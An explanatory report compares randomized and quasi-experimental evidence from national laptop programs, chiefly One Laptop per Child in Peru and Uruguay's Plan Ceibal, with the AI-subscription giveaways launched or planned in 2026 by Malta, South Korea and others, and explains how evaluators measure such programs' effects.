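# What mass laptop programs predict about national giveaways of AI access

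## From free laptops to free AI subscriptions

A device program is a government scheme that gives pupils or their families computers, or vouchers to buy them. Governments ran many such programs from the mid-2000s on, especially in Latin America, and economists evaluated several rigorously. An AI access giveaway is a newer kind of government scheme that makes an AI assistant such as ChatGPT free or cheaper for a whole population or student body. Malta launched one in May 2026, and South Korea plans to open a far larger one on 15 December 2026.

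In both laptop programs and AI giveaways, a government obtains a general-purpose tool in bulk and gives it to people who might not have bought it, and officials expect some kind of learning to follow. The Indian state of Tamil Nadu combines the two, handing out laptops that come with AI subscriptions. Only the laptop programs have a long record. Researchers in Peru have followed children from primary school to the age of university entrance, whereas most governments are giving out AI before anyone has measured its effect on learning. How well the laptop results predict the effects of AI giveaways depends partly on what governments gave out then and what they are giving out now.

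### The hundred-dollar laptop

One Laptop per Child, the best-known device program, began in January 2005, when Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, announced at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would build a $100 laptop. That November, he and Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, presented a working prototype at a summit in Tunis. MIT News reported in *Annan presents prototype $100 laptop at World Summit on Information Society* that a nonprofit association of the same name as the program would sell the laptops to governments, and schools would issue one to every child.

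The case for the low-cost laptop included a theory of learning. Negroponte said that "the best education may not come from sitting in a traditional classroom" and expected it to come from children exploring on their own. Annan warned against treating the laptop as a magical charm, but he too placed the magic inside the child, and he did not mention schools in that warning. On this theory, poor children lack access to a laptop and will learn once they have one, even without a teacher who knows what to do with it.

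Fewer laptops were made than expected, and they cost more. Negroponte had estimated that shipments could reach 150 million a year by the end of 2007. According to *One Laptop Per Child*, a 2009 assessment in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the manufacturer had produced 370,500 by the third quarter of 2008, and the price stood at $199. Deployment added 5 to 10 percent, and teacher training, extra software and maintenance added further costs. The One Laptop per Child association at first required orders of at least a million machines, cut that to 250,000 in April 2007 and finally dropped the minimum. India's education ministry did not take part, mainly because the money would have come at the expense of teachers, buildings and other materials.

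Other governments did buy the laptops. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024), in *Laptops in the Long-Run*, put the eventual price at about $200 each and found that 82 percent of the association's laptops went to Latin America, including 902,000 to Peru and 585,000 to Uruguay. More broadly, governments in 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries gave public school pupils almost 10 million laptops between 2006 and 2012. Governments returned to the idea when schools closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. From 2020 to 2022, the Dominican Republic gave out 1.5 million devices to students and teachers, Kenya 1.2 million tablets and Peru another million.

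Children in rural Peru's laptop program received a rugged laptop with about 200 e-books and 39 applications, including a word processor, a calculator, games, and music and programming tools. They had no internet connection, and nothing on the laptop could answer a question about fractions or do a child's homework. The government expected teachers to attend a one-week, 40-hour training course.

### Who gets AI free, and on what terms

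The AI schemes of 2026 differ from one another more than the laptop programs did. They vary in who qualifies, what people must do to get access, and how long it lasts.

Under Malta's AI għal Kulħadd ("AI for All"), which the government launched on 16 May 2026, citizens and residents aged 14 and over who complete a free online course can receive a year's free subscription to an AI product. According to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026), the course takes about two hours, and participants can choose between ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month consumer plan, and Microsoft 365 Personal with its Copilot assistant. The University of Malta developed the course, which has three modules covering the fundamentals and critical use of AI, AI in everyday life, and AI for learning. Participants must finish all three and answer the assessments. According to OpenAI (2026), the company behind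 ChatGPT, Maltese citizens abroad are also eligible. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, the agency in charge, states in its terms for *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)* that the licence is free for 12 months and that the agency has no obligation to renew it or fund a further period.

Nobody outside the deal knows what Malta pays OpenAI. The Next Web calculated in *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) that a year of ChatGPT Plus for all of the country's roughly 540,000 inhabitants would cost about $130 million at retail prices, but assumed that Malta pays much less. The Maltese newspaper Illum reported in *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* that the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, refused in November to publish the agreement, saying that it contains commercially sensitive information.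 He offered to show it in confidence to the opposition member of parliament who had asked for it.

Schembri has been more forthcoming about numbers. After seven weeks, more than 29,000 people had registered and started the program, and 15,839 had finished all three courses and received a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). On 3 November he gave parliament the latest count, published by Illum, of about 50,000 applicants and about 32,000 people who had completed the course. Those who completed it were close to two thirds of the applicants but only about 6 percent of the population (a somewhat larger share of those old enough to qualify). At the full retail price of ChatGPT Plus, 32,000 subscriptions would cost less than $8 million.

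In July 2026 Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim promoted free AI subscriptions limited to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, as The Star reported in *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026).

South Korea's "AI for All" promises all 51 million residents a general-purpose chatbot without usage limits. It shares its English name with Malta's scheme but is quite different, and residents don't have to pass a course. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026) describes it as the centerpiece of President Lee Jae Myung's AI plans. Teams led by three Korean companies, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, have built the services. As of 2 December, the services had not launched, although the science ministry had set 15 December as the date and each company was carrying out a final review, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under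 gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

The Korean government has tied its help to the use of Korean technology. Nam (2026) reports in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* that at least half of the models in a service must be domestic ones that their makers trained independently, and at least 30 percent of usage must go to domestic models from other companies. In return, the government lends each operator the computing power of 256 Nvidia B200 chips, which the operator must match with its own investment. State support for chip and running costs should start in 2027. It is unclear whether access can remain "unlimited" once the public starts using the services. Nam estimates that 256 such chips could serve about 18.4 million daily users, but only if each user asks a fairly small model four short questions a day. Long conversations, larger models or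 the personal AI agents that the ministry wants to add in 2027 would quickly reduce that number.

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told a cabinet meeting on 1 December that the service would be almost 90 percent as good as some paid foreign services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). A day later, according to The Korea Herald, he put it on a par with the services of global companies. The chatbot will also help with taxes and official certificates. The meaning of "free" may also change, since Lee suggested at the cabinet meeting that users could earn a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI.

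A separate Korean program leaves more of the choice of product to universities. On 6 December 2026 the education ministry announced that it would give universities around 20 billion won (about $15.1 million) in 2027 toward paid AI subscriptions for undergraduates and graduate students. The program starts in March, and universities must cover part of the cost. The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026) adds that 167 universities have expressed interest and that poorer ones, such as small private universities outside the capital region, will get larger subsidies. At ChatGPT Plus's consumer price, the ministry's money would buy only about 63,000 subscriptions for a year, although bulk discounts and the universities' own contributions would increase that number.

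School systems mostly get AI through licences for institutions. OpenAI (2026) introduced its program for this, Education for Countries, in January with eight members: Estonia, Greece, Italy's conference of university rectors, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates. Members get ChatGPT Edu (a version for schools and universities), training and certificates for teachers, and joint research on learning. Teachers usually get access first. University students then get it directly, while secondary school pupils start in small pilots, though Estonia's national program, AI Leap, has already gone well past that stage. In a May 2026 update, OpenAI added Singapore and promised another group of countries later in the year. It also reported that more than 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan had completed training, and that 44,000 active ones sent 1.5 million prompts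 in the first month, or about 34 each. In Jordan, according to the update, more than a million students had used an AI education assistant called Siraj. Neither announcement includes a price or identifies who pays.

Companies also give AI to students without government involvement. Google offers college students in India a free year of AI Plus, a paid tier of its Gemini assistant, until 31 December 2026. Google's *Start the academic year with one year of Gemini, on us* sets the terms of an ordinary trial. Students must enter a payment method, and unless they cancel, Google charges them $4.99 a month or the local equivalent after the free year. The same offer runs in more than 140 markets. Because it is marketing rather than a public program, it falls outside the definition of an AI access giveaway. It is still relevant because a government that buys subscriptions for students may be buying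 something a company would have given them anyway, at least for a year.

### Three aims under one name

Officials tend to give several reasons for these schemes at once. Three of the reasons concern education, and each requires different evidence.

One aim is for pupils to learn school subjects such as mathematics, history or chemistry, and the natural test is an exam they sit without the assistant. Another is for them to learn to use AI, which includes writing useful requests, noticing false answers and knowing when not to use the tool. The test for this has to include the assistant. The third aim is equal access, which can be checked by comparing what richer and poorer students have and use, without testing anybody's knowledge.

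Malta's program is mainly about the use of AI. The government says its primary objective is to help the public understand the technology, and *The philosophy behind Malta's national AI literacy programme*, by the course lead, Seychell, calls AI literacy a public foundation that private firms and individuals can build on. In the launch statement, the government also promises continuous learning and better work, and the deputy prime minister, Ian Borg, insists that nobody should be left behind. South Korea's university subsidy is almost entirely about equal access. The ministry wants to keep differences in family income from becoming differences in AI use. "AI for All" shares that aim and adds others that have little to do with education. CNA's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026) cites both the digital divide and the goal of reducing reliance on foreign platforms,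 and Lee has spoken of national security. Education for Countries comes closest to promising better learning in school, but OpenAI also justifies it as a way to prepare students for the workforce and save teachers administrative work.

Treating the aims as one makes it easy to declare success, because a government can bring about equal access more or less by decree. Haggard argues that the South Korean state can select operators, supply chips and open the service, but that the benefit to people depends on things that happen elsewhere. A program can also reach one aim and miss the next. In Peru, children in the laptop program became clearly better at operating the laptop but did no better on school tests. An AI program could in principle do worse, because students who become very good at getting finished essays out of an assistant have learned to use AI but may have learned less of everything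 else.

### How evaluators measure a giveaway

Comparing people who have a laptop or an AI subscription with people who don't is a poor way to measure its effect, because the two groups usually differ to begin with. Peru's government, for instance, sent its first laptops to the poorest regions, so a simple comparison with the rest of the country would have made the laptops look harmful. In Malta, a similar comparison would probably make the scheme look more useful than it is, because the 32,000 people who finished a voluntary course are probably keener on learning than people who never signed up.

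In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the program, so researchers can attribute later differences to the program. Cueto and colleagues studied 531 rural primary schools in Peru. A lottery had assigned 296 of them to receive laptops and 235 to a control group, so the two groups were alike on average at the start.

Where there was no lottery, researchers can sometimes use an eligibility rule instead. In a regression discontinuity, they compare people just above and just below a cutoff, who are otherwise alike. Malaysia's scheme would allow this in principle because it has an upper age limit. People a few weeks too old to qualify hardly differ from those just young enough, so if the two groups later diverge, the subscription is the likely reason. But the method estimates the effect only for people near the cutoff, so a study of Malaysians around the upper age limit would reveal little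 about 18-year-olds.

Researchers compare results from different tests using the standard deviation, or SD, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. An effect of 0.1 SD moves a median pupil from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. In *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues concluded that they could rule out gains in second-grade test scores larger than 0.05 SD. A gain of that size would have moved the median pupil to the 52nd percentile.

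Two further terms deal with the fact that people do not always use what they are given. Take-up is the share of those offered a program who use it. The effect of the offer is the average effect on everyone who received the offer, users and non-users alike. If the offer changes nothing for those who ignore it, the two are linked by a simple product:

effect of the offer = take-up × average effect on users

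If a university offers all its students an AI subscription, 40 percent use it, and the users' exam results rise by 0.1 SD, the effect of the offer is 0.04 SD averaged across all students. In Malta, where completers make up about 6 percent of the population, even a large benefit of 0.2 SD to each of them would raise the national average by only about 0.01 SD, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. Evaluators of public programs care about the effect of the offer because a ministry can decide only what to offer. Measuring this effect also avoids comparing users with non-users, which would bring back the problem of keen volunteers.

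The last concept, added access, means the access a program creates beyond what people would have had without it. In the Peruvian trial it was large at first. By the end of 2009 the program schools had gone from no such laptops to one per pupil. Then the government began giving some to the control schools as well, and by 2019 these had 0.4 per pupil, while laptops in the program schools had started to break or go missing. By that time the trial compared one laptop per pupil, at most, with 0.4. (The findings of Cueto and colleagues also hold for the earlier years, when the difference was larger.)

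A national AI giveaway reaches many people who already use AI. The Korean government estimates that around 23 million people, or 44.5 percent of the population, use generative AI, according to Nam. *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) cites a market research firm that counted nearly as many users of ChatGPT alone in February. Use is higher among students. In a survey by Malta's further and higher education authority, more than 91 percent of students used AI every week, and almost 80 percent of further education institutions had no formal rules about it, as Illum reported in *Aktar minn 91% tal-istudenti jużaw l-intelliġenza artifiċjali kull ġimgħa* in November 2026. A government subscription gives higher limits and a better model to a student who already uses a free chatbot, but a retired person who has never used one gains the chatbot itself.

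## Randomized trials that gave children computers

Rural Peru was a nearly ideal place to test whether computers affect learning, because hardly anyone there already had a computer. In 2008 the schools in the government's lottery had about two computers for every 100 pupils, and almost none had an internet connection. Economists used the lottery to study two separate groups of schools, measuring effects after 15 months in one group and following schools and pupils for ten years in the other.

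### The first 15 months in rural Peru

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) compared 209 schools in the program with 110 control schools. Cristia and colleagues' 2017 article covers 318 schools in total. Most laptops arrived around August 2009, and the researchers tested pupils in October and November 2010. By then, program schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in control schools.

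The children used the laptops. In the week before the survey, 82 percent of pupils in program schools had used a computer at school, against 26 percent in control schools, and 42 percent had used one at home, against 4 percent. The researchers also copied the laptops' usage logs, which are more reliable than children's memories. Almost half of the pupils had started at least four sessions in the previous week, and the average session lasted about 40 minutes. Yet the average score in mathematics and language was only 0.003 SD higher in program schools, and the researchers could rule out a gain above 0.11 SD.

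The logs also help explain this. The word processor made up 15 percent of the applications that pupils opened, games 18 percent, music 14 percent and programming tools 5 percent. The laptops had no software that dealt directly with the mathematics or language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions about which activity to use for which learning goal. Pupils with laptops did not read more than the others, even though the laptops came with 200 e-books and only 26 percent of control pupils had more than five books at home. They reported reading an average of three books on the laptop since they got it. They also didn't attend school more often, spend more time on homework or feel more motivated.

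The one hopeful result came from three tests of general mental skills that Cristia and colleagues gave pupils. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a child picks the figure that completes a pattern; in a verbal fluency test, children write down as many words as they can that begin with a given letter; and in a coding test, they match digits to symbols at speed. Pupils in program schools scored 0.09 to 0.13 SD higher on these tests, and the researchers estimated that the combined gain equaled about five months of normal development. The evidence was weak, though. Even for Raven's test, where it was strongest, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 18 trials of a program with no effect. That uncertainty was a reason to test the same skills again, which the ten-year study did.

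### From delivery to learning, link by link

The 531 schools in the study by Cueto and colleagues come from the same initial set as those in the 15-month study, but the two groups don't overlap. When the 15-month study ended in 2011, the government gave laptops to its control schools, so they could no longer serve as a comparison. Cueto and colleagues used national exams and enrollment records for the remaining schools. In November 2013 they also surveyed and tested pupils and teachers in 70 program schools and 70 control schools. Their results show where the program failed between the delivery of the laptops and the exam.

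The program provided a laptop for every pupil within a year but was less successful at training teachers. In control schools, 28 percent of teachers reported training in how to use the laptop, and the figure in program schools was 35 percentage points higher. More than a third of program teachers therefore still reported no training four years after the laptops arrived.

The training also seems to have had little effect on teachers' computer and internet skills. Teachers in program schools did not outscore those in control schools by more than chance would easily explain on tests of using the laptop, an ordinary PC or the internet. Only 168 teachers were compared, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement. The estimated gain in laptop skill was 0.16 SD, but the true gain could plausibly have been zero or twice as large.

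Use in class barely changed. Teachers reported using computers for 3.7 hours in a typical week in control schools and 0.8 hours more in program schools, a difference that could be due to chance. The program added about 15 minutes a week of computer use in mathematics. This small amount of largely unstructured use would probably not change exam results by much.

The laptops may have made some teaching more traditional. In *The Effect of One Laptop Per Child on Teachers' Pedagogical Practices*, Yamada, Lavado and Montenegro (2016) used data from a randomized trial in Peru and found that the laptops made teachers 6 to 13 percentage points less likely to use a student-centered method in which pupils cooperate. One Laptop per Child had hoped for the opposite, promising "collaborative, joyful, self-empowered learning" in its mission statement.

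Pupils in program schools scored 0.40 SD higher than control pupils on a test of using the laptop, enough to move a median pupil to about the 66th percentile. Their skill with ordinary PCs rose by 0.17 SD, though that estimate is uncertain, and their internet skills did not rise measurably. They were 14 percentage points more likely to have used a computer at school for entertainment in the week before the survey. They were also 10 points more likely to have used one there for schoolwork, but that difference could be due to chance.

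Cueto and colleagues neither confirmed nor refuted the gain in general mental skills. They estimated an improvement of 0.14 SD on their combined index, slightly more than Cristia and colleagues had found, but their sample was too small to distinguish this from zero. On Raven's test, which had given the clearest result after 15 months, the difference was now only 0.05 SD.

### How to read a precise null result

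A study can find "no effect" because a program does nothing or because the study is too small to detect what the program does. The margin of error shows which is more likely. For second-grade mathematics from 2009 to 2016, Cueto and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.044 SD with a standard error of 0.049. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if one repeated the study. Adding and subtracting about twice the standard error gives the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well:

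−0.044 ± 1.96 × 0.049, or about −0.14 to +0.05

The data are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than 0.05 SD in mathematics, and Cueto and colleagues put the limit for reading at 0.03 SD. A review of 15 technology programs, cited in the Honduran study below, found an average gain of 0.15 SD. If the Peruvian laptops had raised scores that much, this study would almost certainly have detected it.

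Eight years of exams made this precision possible. The standard error for mathematics in any single year was around 0.1 SD, so a one-year study could not have ruled out effects about 0.2 SD above or below its estimate. The yearly estimates for mathematics ranged from −0.20 to +0.08 SD with no upward trend, so program schools do not seem to have become better at using the laptops over time. This is evidence against a common defense of device programs, that schools need time to learn how to use the technology.

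The study excludes all but tiny gains, but it doesn't exclude a moderate loss, because the interval extends down to −0.14 SD. The result also covers only young children, who had spent at most two years in the program when they took the second-grade exam. For eighth-graders, the estimates were about as precise and again close to zero, at 0.03 SD in mathematics and −0.01 SD in reading. By the same calculation as above, they exclude gains larger than about 0.11 SD in mathematics and 0.09 SD in reading.

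The program probably also made pupils slightly more likely to repeat a grade, though the evidence is not conclusive. In an average year 86.9 percent of pupils in control schools moved up to the next grade, and the program lowered that share by 1 percentage point, with the fall concentrated in third and fourth grade. Peruvian teachers decide who repeats a grade, and from second grade on they hold back children who fail both Spanish and mathematics and don't pass a summer recovery course. *One Laptop Per Child*, an article from April 2025, reports that the result is significant at the usual 5 percent level when taken alone, but only just significant at the 10 percent level after a correction for the number of outcomes examined. The correction is needed because testing many outcomes will produce a few apparent effects by chance.

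Cueto and colleagues changed how they described the laptops' effect on school completion, although their estimates hardly changed. In the abstract of their 2024 working paper, they reported "lower on-time primary and secondary completion," but they warned in the text that the differences did not survive the correction for multiple outcomes. In their 2025 article in the *Journal of Public Economics*, they reported no significant effects on primary or secondary completion. In their 2026 summary, they still put the fall in on-time primary completion at 2.1 percentage points, but described it as too imprecise to exclude no effect. The published wording is a better guide than the older version, which people rely on when they cite this study as proof that laptops kept children from finishing school on time.

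Control schools later received laptops too, but this weakens the results less than it might seem. According to the yearly figures in the working paper, program schools still averaged 0.87 more laptops per pupil than control schools over the eight exam years. If benefits grow in proportion to the number of laptops, correcting for the control schools' laptops raises the largest plausible gain in mathematics from 0.05 to about 0.06 standard deviations.

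The objection is stronger if a few shared laptops give most of the benefit, because about 80 percent of control schools had at least one by 2012. But only 1 percent had one in 2009, and 11 percent in 2010. The estimated effects on mathematics and reading were negative in both years, though each estimate is imprecise on its own. The 15-month study, in which 8 percent of control schools had any of the laptops, found no improvement in test scores either.

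### Ordinary computers and home internet

A more serious objection is that the Peruvian program was a poor test of what computers can do. The laptops were slow and offline, and many never left the school. Only about 40 percent of pupils in the 15-month study took theirs home in the week before the survey, and about a fifth did in the ten-year study. Some laptops stayed at school because principals wanted to protect them or parents thought they would have to pay for damage or theft. Only 0.3 percent of the laptops were stolen, and 13 percent malfunctioned at some point. The two studies therefore provide little evidence about children exploring by themselves at home, which was central to Negroponte's theory. Trials in Lima, California and Beijing gave children computers specifically for home use.

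*One Laptop per Child at Home* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial in Lima that gave about 1,000 of the same laptops to primary school children by lottery. Winners scored about 0.8 SD higher on a test of using the laptop, twice the gain in the rural schools. They did no better in school subjects or on Raven's test, and teachers reported that the winners put in less effort.

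In a later study, *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* (Malamud, Cueto and colleagues, 2018), the researchers followed 540 children in grades 3 to 5 who had won a laptop. They used another lottery to offer 354 of them free high-speed internet at home for eight months. They also held eight training sessions and gave out manuals that pointed children to Wikipedia, the education ministry's websites and Khan Academy, which has free online lessons and exercises. This was much more guidance than a typical giveaway provides, although nobody helped the children with their schoolwork.

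Five months later, children with the internet offer scored 0.3 SD higher on a test of internet skills than children without it. Compared with children who had won nothing, they showed no significant gains in school subjects, and the researchers could rule out improvements above 0.08 SD in mathematics and 0.13 SD in reading. Despite the training, children used the laptops and internet more for entertainment than for learning, according to usage logs. The researchers tested the children again after the summer vacation and still found no improvement. Teachers no longer saw a difference in effort, so the earlier warning about laziness may describe only a temporary effect.

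This weakens the argument that the rural program failed because the laptops were offline, but it doesn't refute it. Five months is a short time. The internet offer also added less access than it appears to, because Lima has internet cafés. Children with the offer were 22 percentage points more likely than children with only a laptop to have used the internet at home in the previous week, but 8 points less likely to have used it at a café. The difference in use across all locations was only 6 points. A non-randomized study has found more favorable results from internet connections in Peruvian schools.

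*Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement* (Fairlie and Robinson, 2013) describes a Californian trial that addressed the complaint about weak laptops. The researchers recruited 1,123 pupils in grades 6 to 10 at 15 schools, all of whom had said in a class survey that they had no computer at home. They gave 559 of them a refurbished desktop with Windows and Microsoft Office, worth about $400 to $500. The control group received theirs at the end of the school year, after the researchers had collected the results. Nobody received training, because the researchers wanted to measure the effect of the computer alone.

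At the end of the year, 81 percent of the treatment group and 26 percent of the control group reported owning a computer. The treatment group used computers about 2.5 hours a week more than the control group. They spent about 0.8 hours of the extra time on schoolwork, 0.8 on games, and 0.6 on social networks. Grades hardly changed, with an estimated effect of −0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The confidence intervals for test scores ran from −0.15 to 0.05 SD in English and −0.16 to 0.04 SD in mathematics. The different uses may have offset one another or been too small to affect grades or scores.

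These figures measure the effect of offering a computer. Because some of the control group bought computers during the year, the offer raised ownership by only 55 percentage points, and Fairlie and Robinson note that the effect of having a computer would be about twice as large. Even when doubled, the upper limits rule out gains above about 0.1 SD. Fairlie and Robinson also looked for groups of pupils who benefited or suffered more than others, such as those with stricter parents or better earlier grades, and found none.

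The exception is the Beijing trial reported in *Can One-to-One Computing Narrow the Digital Divide and the Educational Gap* (Mo, Swinnen and colleagues, 2013), which gave laptops to third-graders from migrant families at poor schools on the city's outskirts. Computer skills rose by 0.33 SD and mathematics scores by 0.17 SD, which would move a median pupil to about the 57th percentile in mathematics. According to Stanford's project page, *One Laptop Per Child*, pupils with laptops were also 14 percent more likely to use computers for learning and 12 percent less likely to watch television.

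The trial had only 150 pupils in each group, spread over 13 schools. With groups that small, raw average scores would often differ by 0.1 SD by chance, although the researchers reduced this problem by also testing everyone at the start. More importantly, the Beijing laptops came with computer-assisted learning software, and each child had an hour of hands-on instruction in how to use it. The trial can't separate the effect of the laptop from that of the software, but the software more plausibly explains the gain in mathematics, because other children learned little from laptops without it.

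### Laptops instead of textbooks

In 2013 the Honduran government's Educatracho program replaced printed textbooks with laptops in one group of poor primary schools and sent printed textbooks to another. The laptops were loaded with mathematics and Spanish textbooks. In *Books or Laptops?*, Bando, Gallego and colleagues (2016) studied 9,600 pupils in 271 of these schools. The laptop schools had internet access, as did about a third of the textbook schools. For security reasons, children could not take the laptops home.

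After one school year, test scores had risen by 0.46 SD in both the laptop group and the textbook group. The laptop group also seems to have gained digital skills. Finding no difference means something else here than it did in rural Peru, because these laptops were compared with textbooks rather than added to whatever schools were already doing. Matching textbooks is a respectable result, especially since the laptops arrived later and some teachers did not start using them until June. The comparison was imperfect, though, because pupils in both groups could probably use old textbooks in the meantime. In the published version, Bando and colleagues (2017) write that they "fail to reject that there were no differences," which is weaker than proof that laptops and books are equally good.

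Because the laptops replaced textbooks, the costs of the two can also be compared directly. Bando and colleagues calculated that each $100 spent on laptops was associated with a gain of 1 SD, and each $100 spent on textbooks with a gain of 1.6 SD. Laptops are expensive to buy and maintain, but adding a digital textbook costs little, so the researchers estimated that laptops would be the better value if they replaced five textbooks per pupil instead of two. These figures can be used to compare laptops with textbooks, but not to measure what either adds to ordinary teaching, because every school in the trial received one or the other and pupils would have learned something during the year without either.

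### Skills that school tests do not measure

The trials tested more than school subjects, which partly answers an objection that supporters of One Laptop per Child could raise, that exams in mathematics and reading miss what computers teach. In Lima, Malamud and colleagues measured children's self-esteem and gave them six kinds of cognitive test, including ones for working memory, spatial reasoning and executive functioning (the ability to plan and control one's attention). Internet access made no significant difference to any of these. Together with the earlier null result on Raven's test in Lima, this makes the cognitive gains that Cristia and colleagues saw after 15 months look more like chance results, although the rural children in their study used laptops in a different setting and had much less other technology.

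Long-term records can reveal benefits that researchers didn't test for. If laptops had made children more curious or persistent, more of them might have stayed in school or gone on to university. Cueto and colleagues found no significant effect on either. But the university result is weak evidence, because it covers only pupils who were in second grade in 2009, and just 6 percent of that group in the control schools enrolled on time. A change of one or two percentage points would have been important for those pupils but very hard to detect.

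Children reliably learned how to use the computers, but some of that skill was specific to the device. The Peruvian laptops ran Linux with a children's interface called Sugar, and rural pupils improved much more on a test of that system than on one for ordinary PCs. The skills carried over better in Lima, where children who had been offered laptops also did significantly better on a Windows-based test. The benefit also depends on whether children already have access to computers. In California, where children could use them at school, in libraries and at friends' houses, Fairlie and Robinson found that a free home computer did not improve pupils' computer knowledge.

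## National device programs studied without a lottery

Governments seldom hand out computers by lottery. They choose recipients by income, by region or by which schools apply, and they often try to reach every child, which leaves no control group. Economists who study these programs instead compare recipients with people the program missed or reached late, so their results depend on how comparable the two groups are.

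### Romania's 200-euro vouchers

The comparison closest to a lottery comes from Romania. In 2008 the education ministry awarded about 35,000 vouchers, each worth 200 euros (about $300), to help the families of low-income public school pupils buy a computer. Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2010) used the ministry's selection rule for a regression discontinuity in *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital*.

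The ministry ranked applicants by family income and gave vouchers to the poorest first until none were left. The income of the last family to get one became the cutoff. A family could hardly have aimed to land just below the cutoff, because it depended on how many others applied and what they earned, so it was fair to compare families just below it with those just above. A year later, the researchers interviewed about 3,500 households and compared children's grades at each income level. If the vouchers had no effect, grades should change smoothly with income, even at the cutoff. The size of any sudden jump there is the estimated effect of winning a voucher.

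Several things jumped. In a later overview, Malamud (2019), in *The Effect of Home Computers and the Internet on Children's Human Capital*, reports that winning a voucher made a family over 50 percentage points more likely to own a computer, and that children used one for three to four hours more a week. Their grades in mathematics, Romanian and English were significantly lower, though their grades for behavior were not. They did better on a test of computer skills and, with somewhat weaker evidence, on Raven's test of reasoning. As in the Californian trial, the effects of actually having a computer would be almost twice as large. (Economists have also used the cutoff to study how the vouchers affected voting.)

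How children spent their time helps explain the lower grades. The ministry encouraged sellers to install educational software, but sellers rarely did. Most of the computers had games, and children spent most of their computer time playing them. There was also some evidence that winners spent less time on homework and reading for pleasure.

The trials in Lima and California found no such fall in grades. Pupils in California spent some of their extra computer time on schoolwork, whereas few Romanian children did. The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the California trial could not rule out a moderate fall.

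The voucher seemed to do less harm to grades where parents had rules about homework, and children in those homes still gained computer skills. Rules about computer use seemed to reduce the gain in computer skills without protecting grades. This suggests that insisting on homework works better than rationing the computer, but Malamud calls the results "merely speculative."

He is cautious because parents chose whether to have rules, whereas a cutoff determined who got a voucher. Parents who enforce homework may also help with it or talk to teachers more often, and either could have protected the grades. The researchers also asked about rules a year after the vouchers arrived. By then, some parents may have introduced rules because their child's grades were falling, which would make rules look less useful than they were.

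### Laptops for every public school pupil in Uruguay

Between 2007 and 2009, Uruguay's Plan Ceibal gave every pupil in public primary schools a laptop to take home, regardless of family income, and installed wireless internet in schools and public squares. It was therefore a much better test of connected laptops than the program in rural Peru, but researchers could only compare children who got their laptops early with those who got them late.

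De Melo, Machado and Miranda (2014), in *The Impact of a One Laptop per Child Program on Learning*, used the test scores of about 2,000 pupils at 90 schools. The pupils took tests in October 2006, when they were in third grade, and again in October 2009, when some had owned a laptop for almost two years and others for less than a month. The researchers compared each pupil's improvement with how long the pupil had owned a laptop. Their initial estimate was a statistically significant gain in mathematics of 0.16 SD for each year with a laptop.

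That result depended on where the pupils lived. The government handed out laptops in the provinces first and in the capital, Montevideo, last, so the pupils who had had them longest were mostly provincial. If provincial schools were improving faster for some other reason, the estimated effect of the laptops would be too high. De Melo and colleagues found evidence that the regions were changing in different ways. By 2007, for instance, the share of teachers with less than five years' experience had fallen by 5 percentage points in Montevideo relative to the rest of the country. When the researchers allowed for a separate trend in Montevideo, the estimated gain in mathematics fell to 0.04 SD a year, and the estimate for reading was −0.07 SD.

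De Melo and colleagues conclude that the program had no effect on test scores, but their estimate is much less precise than the one from rural Peru. The 95 percent confidence interval for mathematics runs from about −0.14 to +0.22 SD a year, so the laptops could have done a lot of good or some harm. The estimates also change with the method. When Montevideo is left out, comparing individual pupils gives a gain of 0.15 SD a year and comparing school averages gives a loss of 0.02 SD, though neither differs significantly from zero.

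How schools used the laptops is a better reason to doubt a large gain. In the 2009 survey, only 26 percent of pupils used their laptops every day or almost every day in mathematics classes, and almost half used them less than once a week. Two thirds said they mainly used the laptop in class to search for information online. Even that was difficult, because 83 percent of principals reported that fewer than half of their pupils could connect at once. Teacher training was optional. The program also expanded access by less than the number of laptops it handed out, since 65 percent of the pupils' households already had another computer. Nevertheless, 86 percent of principals believed that Plan Ceibal had improved learning, which suggests that the opinions of the people who run such programs are poor evidence of their effects.

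*Technology and Educational Choices* (Yanguas, 2018) examines the later outcomes of Uruguayan pupils. Those who were finishing middle school when the program reached their province just missed getting a laptop. Yanguas checked whether the existing trend in educational attainment across cohorts changed abruptly with the first cohort to get laptops, and it didn't. The estimated gain averaged three weeks of schooling, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the program did not increase enrollment after secondary school. But teenage pregnancy fell considerably. Yanguas suggests that girls had better information about contraception, or that online entertainment gave teenagers less need to socialize.

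She also found that the laptops affected what students chose to study at university, but this finding was less stable across versions of her paper. In her 2018 draft, more students chose health-related subjects, fewer chose the arts, and there was weak evidence that more chose science and technology. According to Cueto and colleagues, the version published in 2020 has some evidence of a shift from science and technology to the social sciences.

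### Schools and districts that got devices first

In several other places, only some schools had devices. Studies of these programs differ on whether the devices helped or harmed learning.

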